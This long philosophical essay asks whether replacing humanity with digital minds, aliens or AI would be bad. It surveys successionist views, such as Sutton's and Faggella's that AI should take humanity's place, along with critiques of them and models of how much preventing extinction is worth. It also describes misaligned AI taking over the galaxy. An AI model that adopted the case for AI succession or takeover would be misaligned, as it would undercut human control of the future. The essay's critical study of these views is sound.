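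Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, gave the opposite answer to Williams's question. In a May 2023 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, the economist Tyler Cowen told him he didn't think he knew any utilitarians who would sign up to fight on the aliens' side. Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one." When Cowen pressed him, Singer said he was assuming that the aliens are wiser than we are, know how to make the world better for everyone, and give full weight to human interests.

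These assumptions make his answer less shocking than it sounds, because they rule out conquerors who don't care what happens to us. They also make the case very unrealistic. Nobody facing a real fleet could be confident that its commanders had weighed human interests fairly, because commanders who hadn't would probably claim that they had. Someone could also accept that the aliens' world would be better and still refuse to help them, just as someone can refuse to push the man off the footbridge.

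In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists intercept messages from an approaching alien fleet and learn that it plans to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, but Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to win. He thinks this is because the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. He compares the humans to Native Americans facing English colonists, whom nobody would call racist for wanting to survive.

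This objection, like the one to a conquering human army, is no reason to prefer the human future when nobody uses force. Alexander accepts this and says he would be most willing to be replaced by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

A utilitarian may distrust the feeling that people should resist the fleet. Resisting an invader usually discourages the next one, so people have good reason to be disposed to fight back, and they may still feel they should in a unique case where there is no one left to deter. This could explain the feeling without showing that it is wrong.

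Another way to favour humans without appealing to species is to argue that we owe more to members of our own communities. Governments reason this way when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that an AI that has worked with someone for years as an adviser or assistant may be a closer companion than a distant human stranger. On this view, whether humans come first depends on whom people share their lives with, and some digital minds could be among those we owe the most.

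### What replacement would destroy

G. A. Cohen's defence of existing valuable things gives a reason for keeping humanity that does not depend on siding with our own species. Cohen thinks we should value good things themselves and not only the amount of value they contain. Someone who cared only about the amount would swap a fine painting, or a friend, for a slightly better one without regret. Cohen applied his view to his Oxford college, All Souls. He did not want reformers to turn it into a different institution, even a better one.

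Humanity is a good candidate for this kind of protection because it is a single thing with a long history, and no successor, however happy, could be that same thing. Cohen's view might also explain why the last exchange in the table seems so much worse than the first, since every exchange removes one human but only the last also removes humanity.

The main objection is that the gain may be large enough to justify replacing humanity. Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify losing something that already exists, and in the table, well-being rises a thousandfold. Even if the value of existing things counted a hundred times as much, the digital minds would still outweigh humanity. Cohen's followers could refuse to compare humanity and the digital minds on a single scale, but they would then need another way to decide when a gain is large enough.

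Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on the survival of strangers far more than we realize, which bears directly on Shiller's claim that we could lose little by going extinct. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. He also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody can have children and humanity is dying out. The reader dies no sooner in either case, but Scheffler still expects that many activities, from cancer research to writing books, would come to seem pointless, and that people might even struggle to enjoy music or food.

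If Scheffler is right, the last human generation would lose a great deal for the sake of its successors' happiness. He reached his prediction by reflection, not experiment, though the experiment on meaning in life that Coleman and colleagues planned would test something close to it. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. We would be puzzled by someone who claimed to value friendship but saw no reason for it to exist after their own death.

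The last generation might not need its successors to be human. A mathematician could be delighted that digital minds will carry on her work, and a composer might be content for them to perform his. If so, Scheffler's argument favours successers who inherit our projects over those who ignore them, like the digital minds in the opening case. The argument is also weaker if replacement is far in the future. Scheffler discusses the scene in *Annie Hall* where young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Audiences laugh because hardly anyone loses heart over an ending so far away. People today could probably get on with their lives if humanity were to be replaced in a hundred thousand years.

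In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar argues that some experiences and ways of living can be valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. A radically enhanced person might have a magnificent life by posthuman standards but lack much of what makes a life good by human standards. Agar thinks humans can reasonably judge a future of such lives by their own standards and reject it.

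Shulman and Bostrom cite another of his arguments, that we have at least a human-relative reason not to create posthumans with greater moral status or potential for well-being, because their claims to resources might override ours. This reason for not creating posthumans depends on accepting that they would deserve the resources.

Tying values to species is a problem because a being's species doesn't determine what it values. An exact digital copy of a human brain would presumably enjoy conversation and music as much as the original did, despite having no body or DNA. Two humans can disagree about almost everything worth living for. If having a humanlike mind is what matters, Agar's view gives us a reason to resist very alien successors, but not a civilisation of digital people who live much as we do.

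### Which successors would be good enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't mind if the future belongs to beings who aren't human, but he thinks that most ways of handing it over would ruin it. In his essay "Value Is Fragile" (2009), he argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one could destroy nearly everything worthwhile. If future beings kept all our values except our dislike of boredom, they might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A future that kept everything except consciousness could have busy cities and brilliant science but nobody to enjoy them. He has compared losing one value to getting one digit wrong in a ten-digit phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

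His claim is partly about how the parts of value combine. If there are ten parts, each with a full score of 1, and one drops to 0, adding the scores leaves 90% of the value, while multiplying them leaves none.

Multiplying the parts of value, so that losing one leaves nothing, seems right for consciousness, since no other good benefits anyone without it. It is much less plausible for most other parts. People can live very good lives without ever enjoying music or having a sense of humour. Boredom is somewhere in between, because a hedonist would consider endlessly replaying one good experience a triumph, while most people would find it horribly empty. Value could therefore be fragile to the loss of a few parts and fairly robust to the loss of others. Yudkowsky mostly warns that an unfamiliar civilisation probably won't flourish, and he gives less reason to reject one that we know does.

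Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky on the risks of advanced AI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger have ranked possible futures by who controls them. The best is one in which humans build superintelligent AI that pursues what they would want on reflection. A future run by humans who never build such AI ranks second, one run by a random alien species ranks third, and one run by a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what its makers would ideally want, ranks last. Soares suspects a large drop in value at each step.

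Soares expects the best future to look unrecognizably strange, with new kinds of digital minds among its citizens. He ranks aliens above misaligned AI because aliens would also have evolved, and so would be more likely to share some of our concerns. A misaligned AI might instead fill the galaxy with copies of some simple, pointless object. He ranks aliens below humans partly because he thinks it quite likely that few advanced alien species are conscious. He says that his probabilities are rough and unstable.

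Soares argues that concern for all sentient beings is itself a human value, in answer to the worry that it is parochial to put one's own species above aliens in the name of caring about everyone. If humans met a species that was about to exterminate a gentler one, they shouldn't care less about the victims to be more even-handed towards the killers. This is a fair reply, but it also makes his ranking less surprising, because measuring every future by what humans would want on reflection gives humans a large advantage. An alien philosopher using alien values might well put the aliens first. Soares would probably agree, since, like Williams, he doesn't think there is any neutral standpoint from which to rank the two.

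His low opinion of misaligned AI is easier to dispute. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that such AIs will probably be conscious, and that because they learn from human writing they will share most of our social and moral concepts. Barnett would grant them some control of the future, as he would human children. Today's AI systems learn a great deal about human morality from text, but they could understand a value without holding it, just as a con artist can understand trust and still exploit it.

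In "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks which AIs we could be glad to see flourish on their own terms, even though they don't share our preferences. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control of the universe would be reasonable. More precisely, an AI is a good successor if we would rather hand over control than take a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance that humans survive and keep control.

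On this definition, a good successor only has to be about 90% as good as humanity, if we ignore the special badness of killing the people alive now. Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align them, but said that with further thought his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%.

Christiano also separates being a good successor from deserving moral concern. A mind can deserve kindness because it can suffer, without being a good successor to humanity. Most of us believe this about cows, for example, and it is just as consistent to want legal protection for digital minds while opposing giving them the future, as many AIMS respondents apparently did.

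Alexander's answer in Astral Codex Ten depends on which of two stories is closer to the truth. In the optimistic one, AIs resemble clever, friendly robots from science fiction. They settle the galaxy, make art we couldn't understand, argue about politics and remember us fondly. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between by default, and thinks we would have to work hard to get successors we could be proud of. He has little hope we could avoid the problem by merging with machines. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with thinking in general, a merged being would soon fall behind pure AI.

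### Advocates of succession and their critics

A few people in the AI industry have gone further than any of these philosophers and welcomed the end of human rule. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, although the machines may "displace us from existence". But even if succession is inevitable, resisting it could still be sensible, just as it is sensible to seek medical treatment although death is inevitable.

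*The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel in Vox, describes an invitation-only symposium she attended in New York in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held it to discuss building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries for now. He said AI might carry it much further and have kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, and suggested that, if so, we should let it.

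Faggella's argument resembles the one about beneficent replacement, but it appeals to consciousness and value in general rather than well-being. It has to assume that AI will be conscious, and nobody knows whether it will be. Even if spreading consciousness is the most important thing we could do, it doesn't follow that humans have to disappear, especially if they could live well with a tiny share of the universe.

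Another guest, a researcher at a major AI company, told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AI has learned from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. This is a weak consolation, because a library that survived us would preserve the same text, and few people would regard it as humanity's successor.

Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. Attendance is thin evidence for this, because people go to meetings for many reasons. At least one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

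Musk was on the other side in 2015, when he told Page that he was pro-human. But *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and many others took the post to mean that Musk was ready to see machines replace us. It could mean that, but Musk was joking and didn't say what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

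Robin Hanson tries to make being succeeded by AIs feel less like defeat. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones, and that future AIs are our descendants. He means this literally, since in the general theory of evolution a descendant is anything that an earlier thing caused and that inherits its tendencies. DNA is only one way to pass tendencies on, and human culture has long used others. Novels can be descendants of their authors in this sense, though not very promising ones. AIs inherit much more of our culture and may reproduce indefinitely.

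Adoptive parents show that people can love a child who doesn't share their DNA, but they love the child they have raised, not descendants in general. Being told that something meets the technical definition of a descendant gives a person no obvious reason to start caring about it. An evolved habit of indulging descendants also doesn't show that we ought to indulge the happier beings that would replace humanity.

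Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is close to Williams's view and has the same limit, because the digital minds would be just as valuable to one another. Her criticism of her own side is more original. Many humanists want technology to cure diseases but not to alter the species, and she cites Pope Leo as an example. Samuel objects that there has never been a fixed human nature to preserve, since even farming changed the shape of our jaws. She wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to welcome. That seems right, although it gives up the simplest reason for refusing replacement, that humans should stay as they are.

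Other critics look at the motives behind the view. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay about the "cheerful apocalyptics". In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price finds two value judgements in their doctrines, a distaste for the human body and a version of the idea that might makes right. The second criticism applies to anyone who infers that AI should replace us because it will be more capable. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held the successionist view and now rejects it, still finds it compelling that nothing in physics or engineering guarantees human superiority to machines. That point concerns ability, but the argument for beneficent replacement depends only on how good the new beings' lives would be, and stronger,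 cleverer beings may not have better lives.

In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offered a psychological explanation for the appeal of successionism. It is painful to believe that one's work, or one's whole society, is heading towards a catastrophe. Ideas that present the catastrophe as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve the pain, so we should expect them to spread whether or not they are true. AI developers therefore have good reason to be suspicious if they find the end of humanity comforting. The explanation doesn't refute successionism, though, and a successionist could explain humanists' views in a similar way, since humanists have an obvious motive for believing that humans are irreplaceable.

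Some people in the AI industry accept a milder outcome than replacement. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes someone at a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, and benevolently if all goes well. He told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Humans would survive and might be very happy, so the arguments about replacing them with happier beings don't apply. Teslo objects because humans would no longer decide their own future. If that is a serious loss, as many readers of *Three Worlds Collide* felt it was, then a future in which every human survives and is happier can still lack something that people have good reason to want.

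## Whether these preferences should count in decisions about the far future

People may have good reason to want humans to go on deciding their own future, but nearly everyone this decision affects hasn't been born yet. Suppose a government could commit the Earth to either the human future or the digital one, and 70% of its citizens preferred the human one. Their preference might be evidence that the human future is better, just as seven out of ten doctors agreeing on a diagnosis is evidence that it is correct. It might also give the citizens a claim to get what they want, as a patient has a claim to refuse an operation even if the doctors are right that she needs it.

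Citizens' preferences could count as evidence about which futures are good, or because citizens have a claim to a say in the decision. Either reason can fail without the other. If citizens are poor judges of strange societies, their agreement is poor evidence, but they could still have a claim to a say. They could also be right about which futures are good even if they have no such claim because the far future is not theirs to decide.

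### How far to trust a dislike of strange societies

How strongly the agreement of 70% of a large population supports a view depends on how reliable people's judgements are and whether they are independent. Suppose 1,001 people independently judge which of two futures is better, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each person's chance falls to 45%, it will almost always be wrong. If everyone shares a bias, such as a preference for the familiar, their judgements aren't independent, and a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one.

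The experience machine studies showed that familiarity affects such judgements. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* discusses a further difficulty, imaginative resistance, which is the trouble people have imagining a world whose norms, especially moral norms, differ from their own. He thinks this makes future values harder to study but not impossible, since historians and anthropologists describe moral outlooks they don't share. But describing an outlook is easier than feeling its appeal, and a survey that asks people which future they prefer depends on their ability to feel that appeal.

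People are probably better judges of some features of a civilisation than of others. They know a lot about coercion, loneliness and grief, so an objection to the Superhappies' compulsory bargain deserves more trust than instinctive discomfort with minds without bodies.

The history of moral opinion gives another reason for doubt. A devout European farmer from 1700 would probably be horrified by a modern city where women vote and run companies, unmarried couples live together, and most people don't go to church on Sunday. Most of us think he would be wrong. If a later society horrifies us, we may be making the same mistake. Danaher observes that we find many of our ancestors' moral beliefs bigoted, and that they would probably find many of ours abhorrent.

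This argument assumes that the farmer is wrong, but we judge him by values he doesn't share. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that history is bound to look like progress towards modern values to people who hold them. The trend also may not continue. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they could fade in a world where human labour is worth nothing.

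The farmer might also be right about some things. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and now kills tens of billions of animals a year. If he were appalled by both caged hens and women voting, many people today would think he was right about the hens and foolish about the voting. So people's dislike of a strange society is some evidence that it is bad, though perhaps not much. Suppose people would dislike 90% of bad future societies and 60% of good ones. If good and bad societies are equally likely, one that people dislike has a 60% chance of being bad, only 10 percentage points higher than if we didn't know their reaction.

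### Change that people can refuse

The farmer sees in an afternoon the changes that his descendants lived through gradually. Karnofsky stressed this difference when he defended people's wariness of utopias. In one of his examples, many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, which is roughly what Huxley feared, but people who want to be monogamous still can be. Karnofsky thinks the change has done more good than harm. A reader in 1932 who imagined everyone living like Huxley's characters was imagining something worse than what happened.

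When a society changes in steps, a few people can try something first while others watch, and everyone can drop it if it goes badly. Those who dislike it can often carry on as before. A change imposed all at once offers none of these protections, and people discover its harms only when it is too late to go back. The argument from past generations therefore supports some humility about a strange society that our descendants might choose for themselves, but it gives hardly any support to installing one now over people's objections.

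A gradual change in values isn't always a reasonable one. Danaher says a society's values can shift in three ways. It can change which beings' interests count, change which things it considers good, or rank those goods differently. Both arguments and material conditions can cause these shifts. He suggests that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution had begun partly because machines had reduced the need for forced labour. A society might similarly come to admire solitary, contented digital minds because they are cheap to run.

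People can also come to accept what others pressured them into. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may well be right, but their disapproval is little evidence of that. It would be better to ask whether people could have refused at each step, and whether those who changed their minds can give reasons that their earlier selves would have recognised as reasons.

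Replacement by newcomers fails this test because nobody lives through the change from one way of life to the other. If digital minds from another star take over after the last human dies, nobody can report that the change was worth it.

### Deferring to people who know more

Perhaps we should leave the question to people better placed to answer it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines human minds copied into computers and gradually enlarged until each fills a fifty-storey building. Millions of them spend a thousand years trying to understand everything that human science, art and philosophy have tried to understand. They would surely know more than we do, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to them.

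Concrete deference means assuming that our questions are good and that these minds know the answers, such as the true theory of population ethics and which beings are conscious. Sublime deference means expecting them to think in ways we can't follow and to have abandoned some of our questions. Someone in 1500 might have expected us to have found the best technique for exorcism by now, but we haven't because we stopped believing in demons.

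Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both ways, and suspects that future thinkers will ask very different questions about consciousness and population ethics, since we are still so confused about them. Whether happy digital minds would be better than modestly happy humans depends on both subjects. If that question is itself confused, neither side's confidence in its answer should count for much. But we can't act today on what future thinkers would say, so their greater knowledge is a reason to leave the decision open for them, not a reason to prefer either future. The case for deferring also depends on their knowing more, not just on their living later, because people in the year 2500 might be less thoughtful than we are, or repeat what their rulers taught them.

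Forethought doubts that people who reflected for much longer would agree. Small differences in values may matter little now but lead people to want very different futures. For example, those who think well-being is pleasure and those who think it is getting what one wants both favour curing diseases today. With enough technology, though, the first group might build minds in undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider nearly worthless because such minds want hardly anything.

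Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them so alien that they won't act on them even if they learn them. Without such truths, little would lead people with different starting points to the same view. People may also not want to act on the views they would reach after more reflection. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they will probably still buy the present.

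### What a wish about other people's lives can claim

Even if present people's preferences are weak evidence, there may still be reason to satisfy them. Some utilitarians hold that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, which seems to include a preference for a human future. But that preference is about other people's lives. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences about what I do or get and external preferences about what others do or get. Dworkin argued that a government that treats its citizens as equals should respect their personal preferences and ignore their external ones.

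In one of Dworkin's examples, racists who aren't ill want a scarce medicine to go to white patients. If the government counts their wishes, a black patient loses out because other people think less of him. Dworkin also wanted to exclude kindly external preferences. Suppose 50 people in a town want a theatre, 40 want a swimming pool, and 20 would use neither but admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. If the council counts everyone, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own.

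A wish for Earth's inhabitants to be human in half a million years is plainly external. If we ignore it, people alive today keep the claims that arise from their own lives, such as a claim not to be killed. The rule doesn't favour the digital future, because it also excludes successionists' wish to see AI inherit the universe and the goodwill of anyone who simply wants digital minds to thrive.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that counting the admirers of athletes isn't double counting. Each person's preference counts once, and leaving the admirers out would give them less say than everyone else. Whether he is right seems to depend on whether the council is measuring benefits or holding a vote. If it is measuring benefits, the admirers shouldn't add to the total, since they won't use the pool. If it is holding a vote, they have as much right to a say as anyone, and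 voters express external preferences whenever they support foreign aid. The voting argument would give present people a right to vote on the far future, but it wouldn't show that a human future benefits them.

Personal and external preferences are also hard to separate. If Scheffler is right, many people would find their own work pointless on learning that humanity was ending. They want meaningful lives for themselves, but the meaning depends on what happens to others. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) considers which preferences a theory might "launder", or filter out, and puts personal preferences based on external ones in a separate category. A utilitarian who filters these out along with purely external preferences will ignore much of what makes people's lives worth living.

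The economist John Harsanyi excluded much less. In an essay included in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he argued for counting the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, except for antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. On this view, someone's wish for human music to survive would count because there is no malice in it, but opposition to the digital future based only on resentment of happier beings would not. A preference that depends on the belief that computers can't feel would also be excluded if that belief is mistaken.

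Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to Harsanyi's exclusion of choices that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement. Heath considers this exclusion inconsistent with the rest of the theory and potentially hostile to liberty. Filtering preferences about the far future poses a similar danger. A government that wanted to hand the planet to machines could dismiss its opponents' love of humanity as envy or status quo bias instead of answering their objections.

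The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Harsanyi should have excluded more preferences. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, he argues that Harsanyi's own reasoning leads to counting happiness rather than preferences, because counting a pure concern for other people's welfare counts that welfare more than once. If a person becomes happier when others thrive, that extra happiness counts, but a desire for others to thrive that doesn't make the person happier adds nothing to the total. On his view, a person's wish to avoid human extinction counts only through the distress they feel at the thought of it, which ends when they die.

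### Wishes about a world one will never see

Derek Parfit asked whether such distant events can affect how well a person's life goes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she is later cured without his knowing. According to a simple desire theory of well-being, her cure makes his life go better. Parfit found this implausible and thought a more promising version of the theory would count only desires about one's own life.

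A preference for a human future is mostly like the wish for the stranger's recovery. Suppose a man wants people in the year 500,000 to have families and funerals. If the world is instead populated by digital minds that have neither, it is hard to see how his life went worse. But some desires about one's own life depend on later events. Suppose a woman spends forty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language so that people can go on speaking it. If newcomers delete the dictionary a century after her death, her life's work has failed, and one could reasonably say that her life went less well than it might have. Digital minds that learned the language would give her what she wanted, even though they aren't human.

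A person can want humanity to survive more than they want their own comfort, and may reject the idea that only the comfort concerns their own good. But a desire can deserve respect even if satisfying it doesn't benefit the person who has it. We carry out people's wills, for example, without supposing that the dead enjoy the results. English law has long limited this respect by restricting how far ahead a will can tie up property, because each generation needs to run its own affairs. The same reason for limits seems to apply to preferences about what happens a million years from now.

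The number of future people also matters. If ten billion people were alive at any time for a million years, and each lived for 80 years, there would be about 125 trillion people in total, or more than 15,000 for each person alive today. Even if present people have some claim over the far future, those who will live in it presumably have a much larger one.

### Preferences that depend on the choice

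We can't simply ask what future people would want, because the choice determines who they are. Suppose 90% of the people in the human future would be glad that humans kept the Earth, and 99% of the digital minds in the digital future would be glad that digital minds got it. Whichever future someone chooses, nearly all its inhabitants will approve. Comparing the percentages doesn't help, because it would favour whichever beings are more easily pleased.

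Builders could make digital minds very easily pleased. Forethought warns that they could design minds that never complain and truly enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. Many groups of people won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but beings who see nothing to protest about cannot win it that way. Danaher notes a related problem, which is that forecasts of future values can be self-fulfilling, because people who find an imagined set of values attractive may change laws and customs until those values become normal.

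One option is to count only the preferences of people who will exist whatever we choose, meaning those alive now and perhaps the next few generations. But that gives a tiny minority control over everyone else. Another is to ignore preferences that someone implanted for their own convenience. This would exclude the happy servants' preferences, but humans didn't choose their tastes either, and many of those came from parents, advertisers and priests who had their own purposes. It might be fairer to ask whether the minds would still endorse their desires after learning where those desires came from and gaining the power to change them, although a designer could presumably build in the endorsement too.

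The remaining option is to judge both futures by an account of well-being that doesn't depend on whether their inhabitants approve of them. This seems unavoidable, but it brings back the disagreement between hedonism and other theories of well-being. Preferences can inform the choice between the futures but can't settle it.

### Where the answer changes a decision

Many decisions don't require settling whether these preferences should count. Nearly everyone wants to prevent nuclear wars and engineered plagues, because these would kill billions of people alive now. The value of unfamiliar civilisations matters more when people must divide spending between preventing extinction and improving humanity's future, and when other beings would use the resources of space if humans didn't.

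Let the value of humanity's future be 1. If humanity goes extinct, others will use a share *s* of the resources that humans would have used, and each unit of resources will yield *r* times as much value in their hands as in ours. The others then produce *s* × *r*, and preventing extinction gains

1 − *sr*.

The relative value *r* reflects people's valuations. Someone who cares about happiness, whoever has it, might set *r* at 0.9 for a flourishing alien civilisation, while someone who also cares a great deal about human culture and descendants might set it at 0.25.

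| Relative value *r* | Gain if others use 80% (*s* = 0.8) | Gain if others use 20% (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

If others would use 80% of the resources, the person who puts *r* at 0.25 values preventing extinction nearly three times as much as the person who puts it at 0.9. The two hardly disagree if others would use only 20%.

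Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects. The first lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The second makes humanity's future 0.5% better if humanity survives. The chance of survival is 90%, so the second project is worth 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. With *s* at 0.8, the first project is worth 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.0080 when *r* is 0.25, and 0.01 × 0.28 = 0.0028 when *r* is 0.9. So the foundation should fund the first project if it puts *r* at 0.25 and the second if it puts *r* at 0.9.

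The calculation assumes that humanity's future is good on balance and that value rises in proportion to resources. It also assumes that the others would neither fight nor trade with humans, and that whatever destroys humanity leaves them unharmed. A hostile AI might spread across space and take the resources from everyone, in which case *r* should measure how good the AI's future would be. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the people who die. At *r* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.8 it gives a gain of −0.2, but this does not justify killing anyone.

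In 2022, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok used a version of this reasoning to argue that discovering aliens nearby would greatly weaken the case for preventing extinction. He imagines an astronomer who sees city lights on the dark side of a planet orbiting Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. If one civilisation is so close, the galaxy probably contains a vast number of them, so we should expect others to fill it if humans don't. Tabarrok concludes that, for anyone who shares Parfit's concern for the distant future and Peter Singer's concern for all sentient beings, a war that kills everyone would then not be much worse than one that kills 99% of people.

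That conclusion holds only if *sr* is extremely close to 1. Bostrom estimates that the future could hold 10^16 human lives. If each counts as much as a life today, and others would use 80% of the resources as well as humans, extinction would still lose a fifth of that value, equivalent to 2 × 10^15 lives. That is about 250,000 times the number of lives lost in the war that kills 99% of today's population. The step from that war to one that kills everyone would be the smaller one only if *sr* were within about one millionth of 1. Tabarrok's more modest claim still holds, that people with these values should care relatively less about extinction and relatively more about how well the future goes.

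He also thinks they should be more willing to gamble. If humanity is alone, losing everything is so bad that it makes sense to accept a duller future for safety. If others would take our place, a technology that might either destroy us or produce a superb civilisation looks more attractive. But someone who puts *r* at 0.25 has little reason to take more risks, so the advice depends on how much a person values an unfamiliar civilisation.

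### How likely others are, and how good

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the researcher Maxime Riché sets out a hypothesis about each part of the product. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that we should make decisions as if civilisations would claim most of the resources within humanity's reach whether or not humanity did, which would make *s* high. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources as others would, which would make *r* close to 1. Riché estimates *s* at 84% and, cautiously, *r* at 90%, which leaves a gain of about 0.24.

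Experts disagree widely about *s*. Riché quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risks, as thinking we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. MacAskill suggests that one could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling the star systems we would otherwise settle at 90%. *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests* (Schreiber, 2025) reports an estimate that the nearest technological civilisation in the Milky Way could be about 33,000 light years away. Such a distance doesn't mean *s* is near zero. A fleet travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cover it in 3.3 million years, and stars will shine for billions of years, so civilisations too rare to meet soon could still use most of the space eventually.

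Riché's high figure for *s* also depends on evidential decision theory, a controversial view that an agent should take into account everything a choice is evidence for. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of you, your choice is evidence of what they will choose. There are more copies of you in universes where civilisations are common, so on this view you should give those universes more weight. Someone who considers only what their own choice causes has less reason to accept the figure.

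The evidence about *r* is even thinner. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that a civilisation must get through a series of filters and nearly winner-takes-all races before it reaches space, which should narrow the range of values held by whoever shapes it. Riché adds that we know so little about alien civilisations that our expectations for them should differ little from our expectations for ourselves. The essayist Brian Tomasik, however, thinks our replacements would plausibly be less compassionate than we are. He grants that beings like bonobos might do better than us, but beings like chimpanzees or killer whales might do much worse. Anthony DiGiovanni observes that humans have extended their moral concern to strangers and some animals but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. We can't tell which of these is unusual because humanity is our only example.

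An *r* of 0.9 means something different when it comes from ignorance about aliens than when it comes from valuing happy aliens almost as much as happy humans. If aliens are equally likely to do 1.5 times or 0.3 times as well as us, the average is 0.9, although neither outcome is close to it. Someone who wants the future to contain human beings and their culture won't raise their estimate just because nobody knows whether aliens are kind. Riché accepts that the similarity hypothesis fails for people who care only about their own precise values and expect humanity to realise them. The surveys and experiments suggest that many people care at least partly about something like this.

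Riché concludes that if both hypotheses hold, preventing nuclear war would matter less for the distant future, though just as much for people alive now. Stopping a badly designed AI from colonising space, for example by training early systems not to pursue this, would matter more, because such an AI might take resources from aliens who would use them better.

### Keeping the decision open

When people disagree this much, it may be best to put off the choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the human future is better, and that choosing correctly is worth 10 and choosing wrongly is worth 2. Choosing the human future now is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. If people waited a few centuries and then had an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the average would rise to 8.4, so waiting would be better even if the delay lost a tenth of that value.

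*Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* reports that MacAskill similarly wants society to aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which it can steer itself towards a near-best future, rather than for any particular idea of the best one.

Waiting somewhat favours the human future, because humans run the planet in the meantime and their customs may become harder to change. But people who delay making digital minds can still make them later, whereas nobody can bring back humanity once it has died out, or ethically switch off ten billion happy minds. Even a supporter of the digital future therefore has some reason to keep humans around for now. The case for waiting is weaker if people will learn nothing from it, or if the most impatient group will act while everyone else deliberates.

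### Dividing what there is

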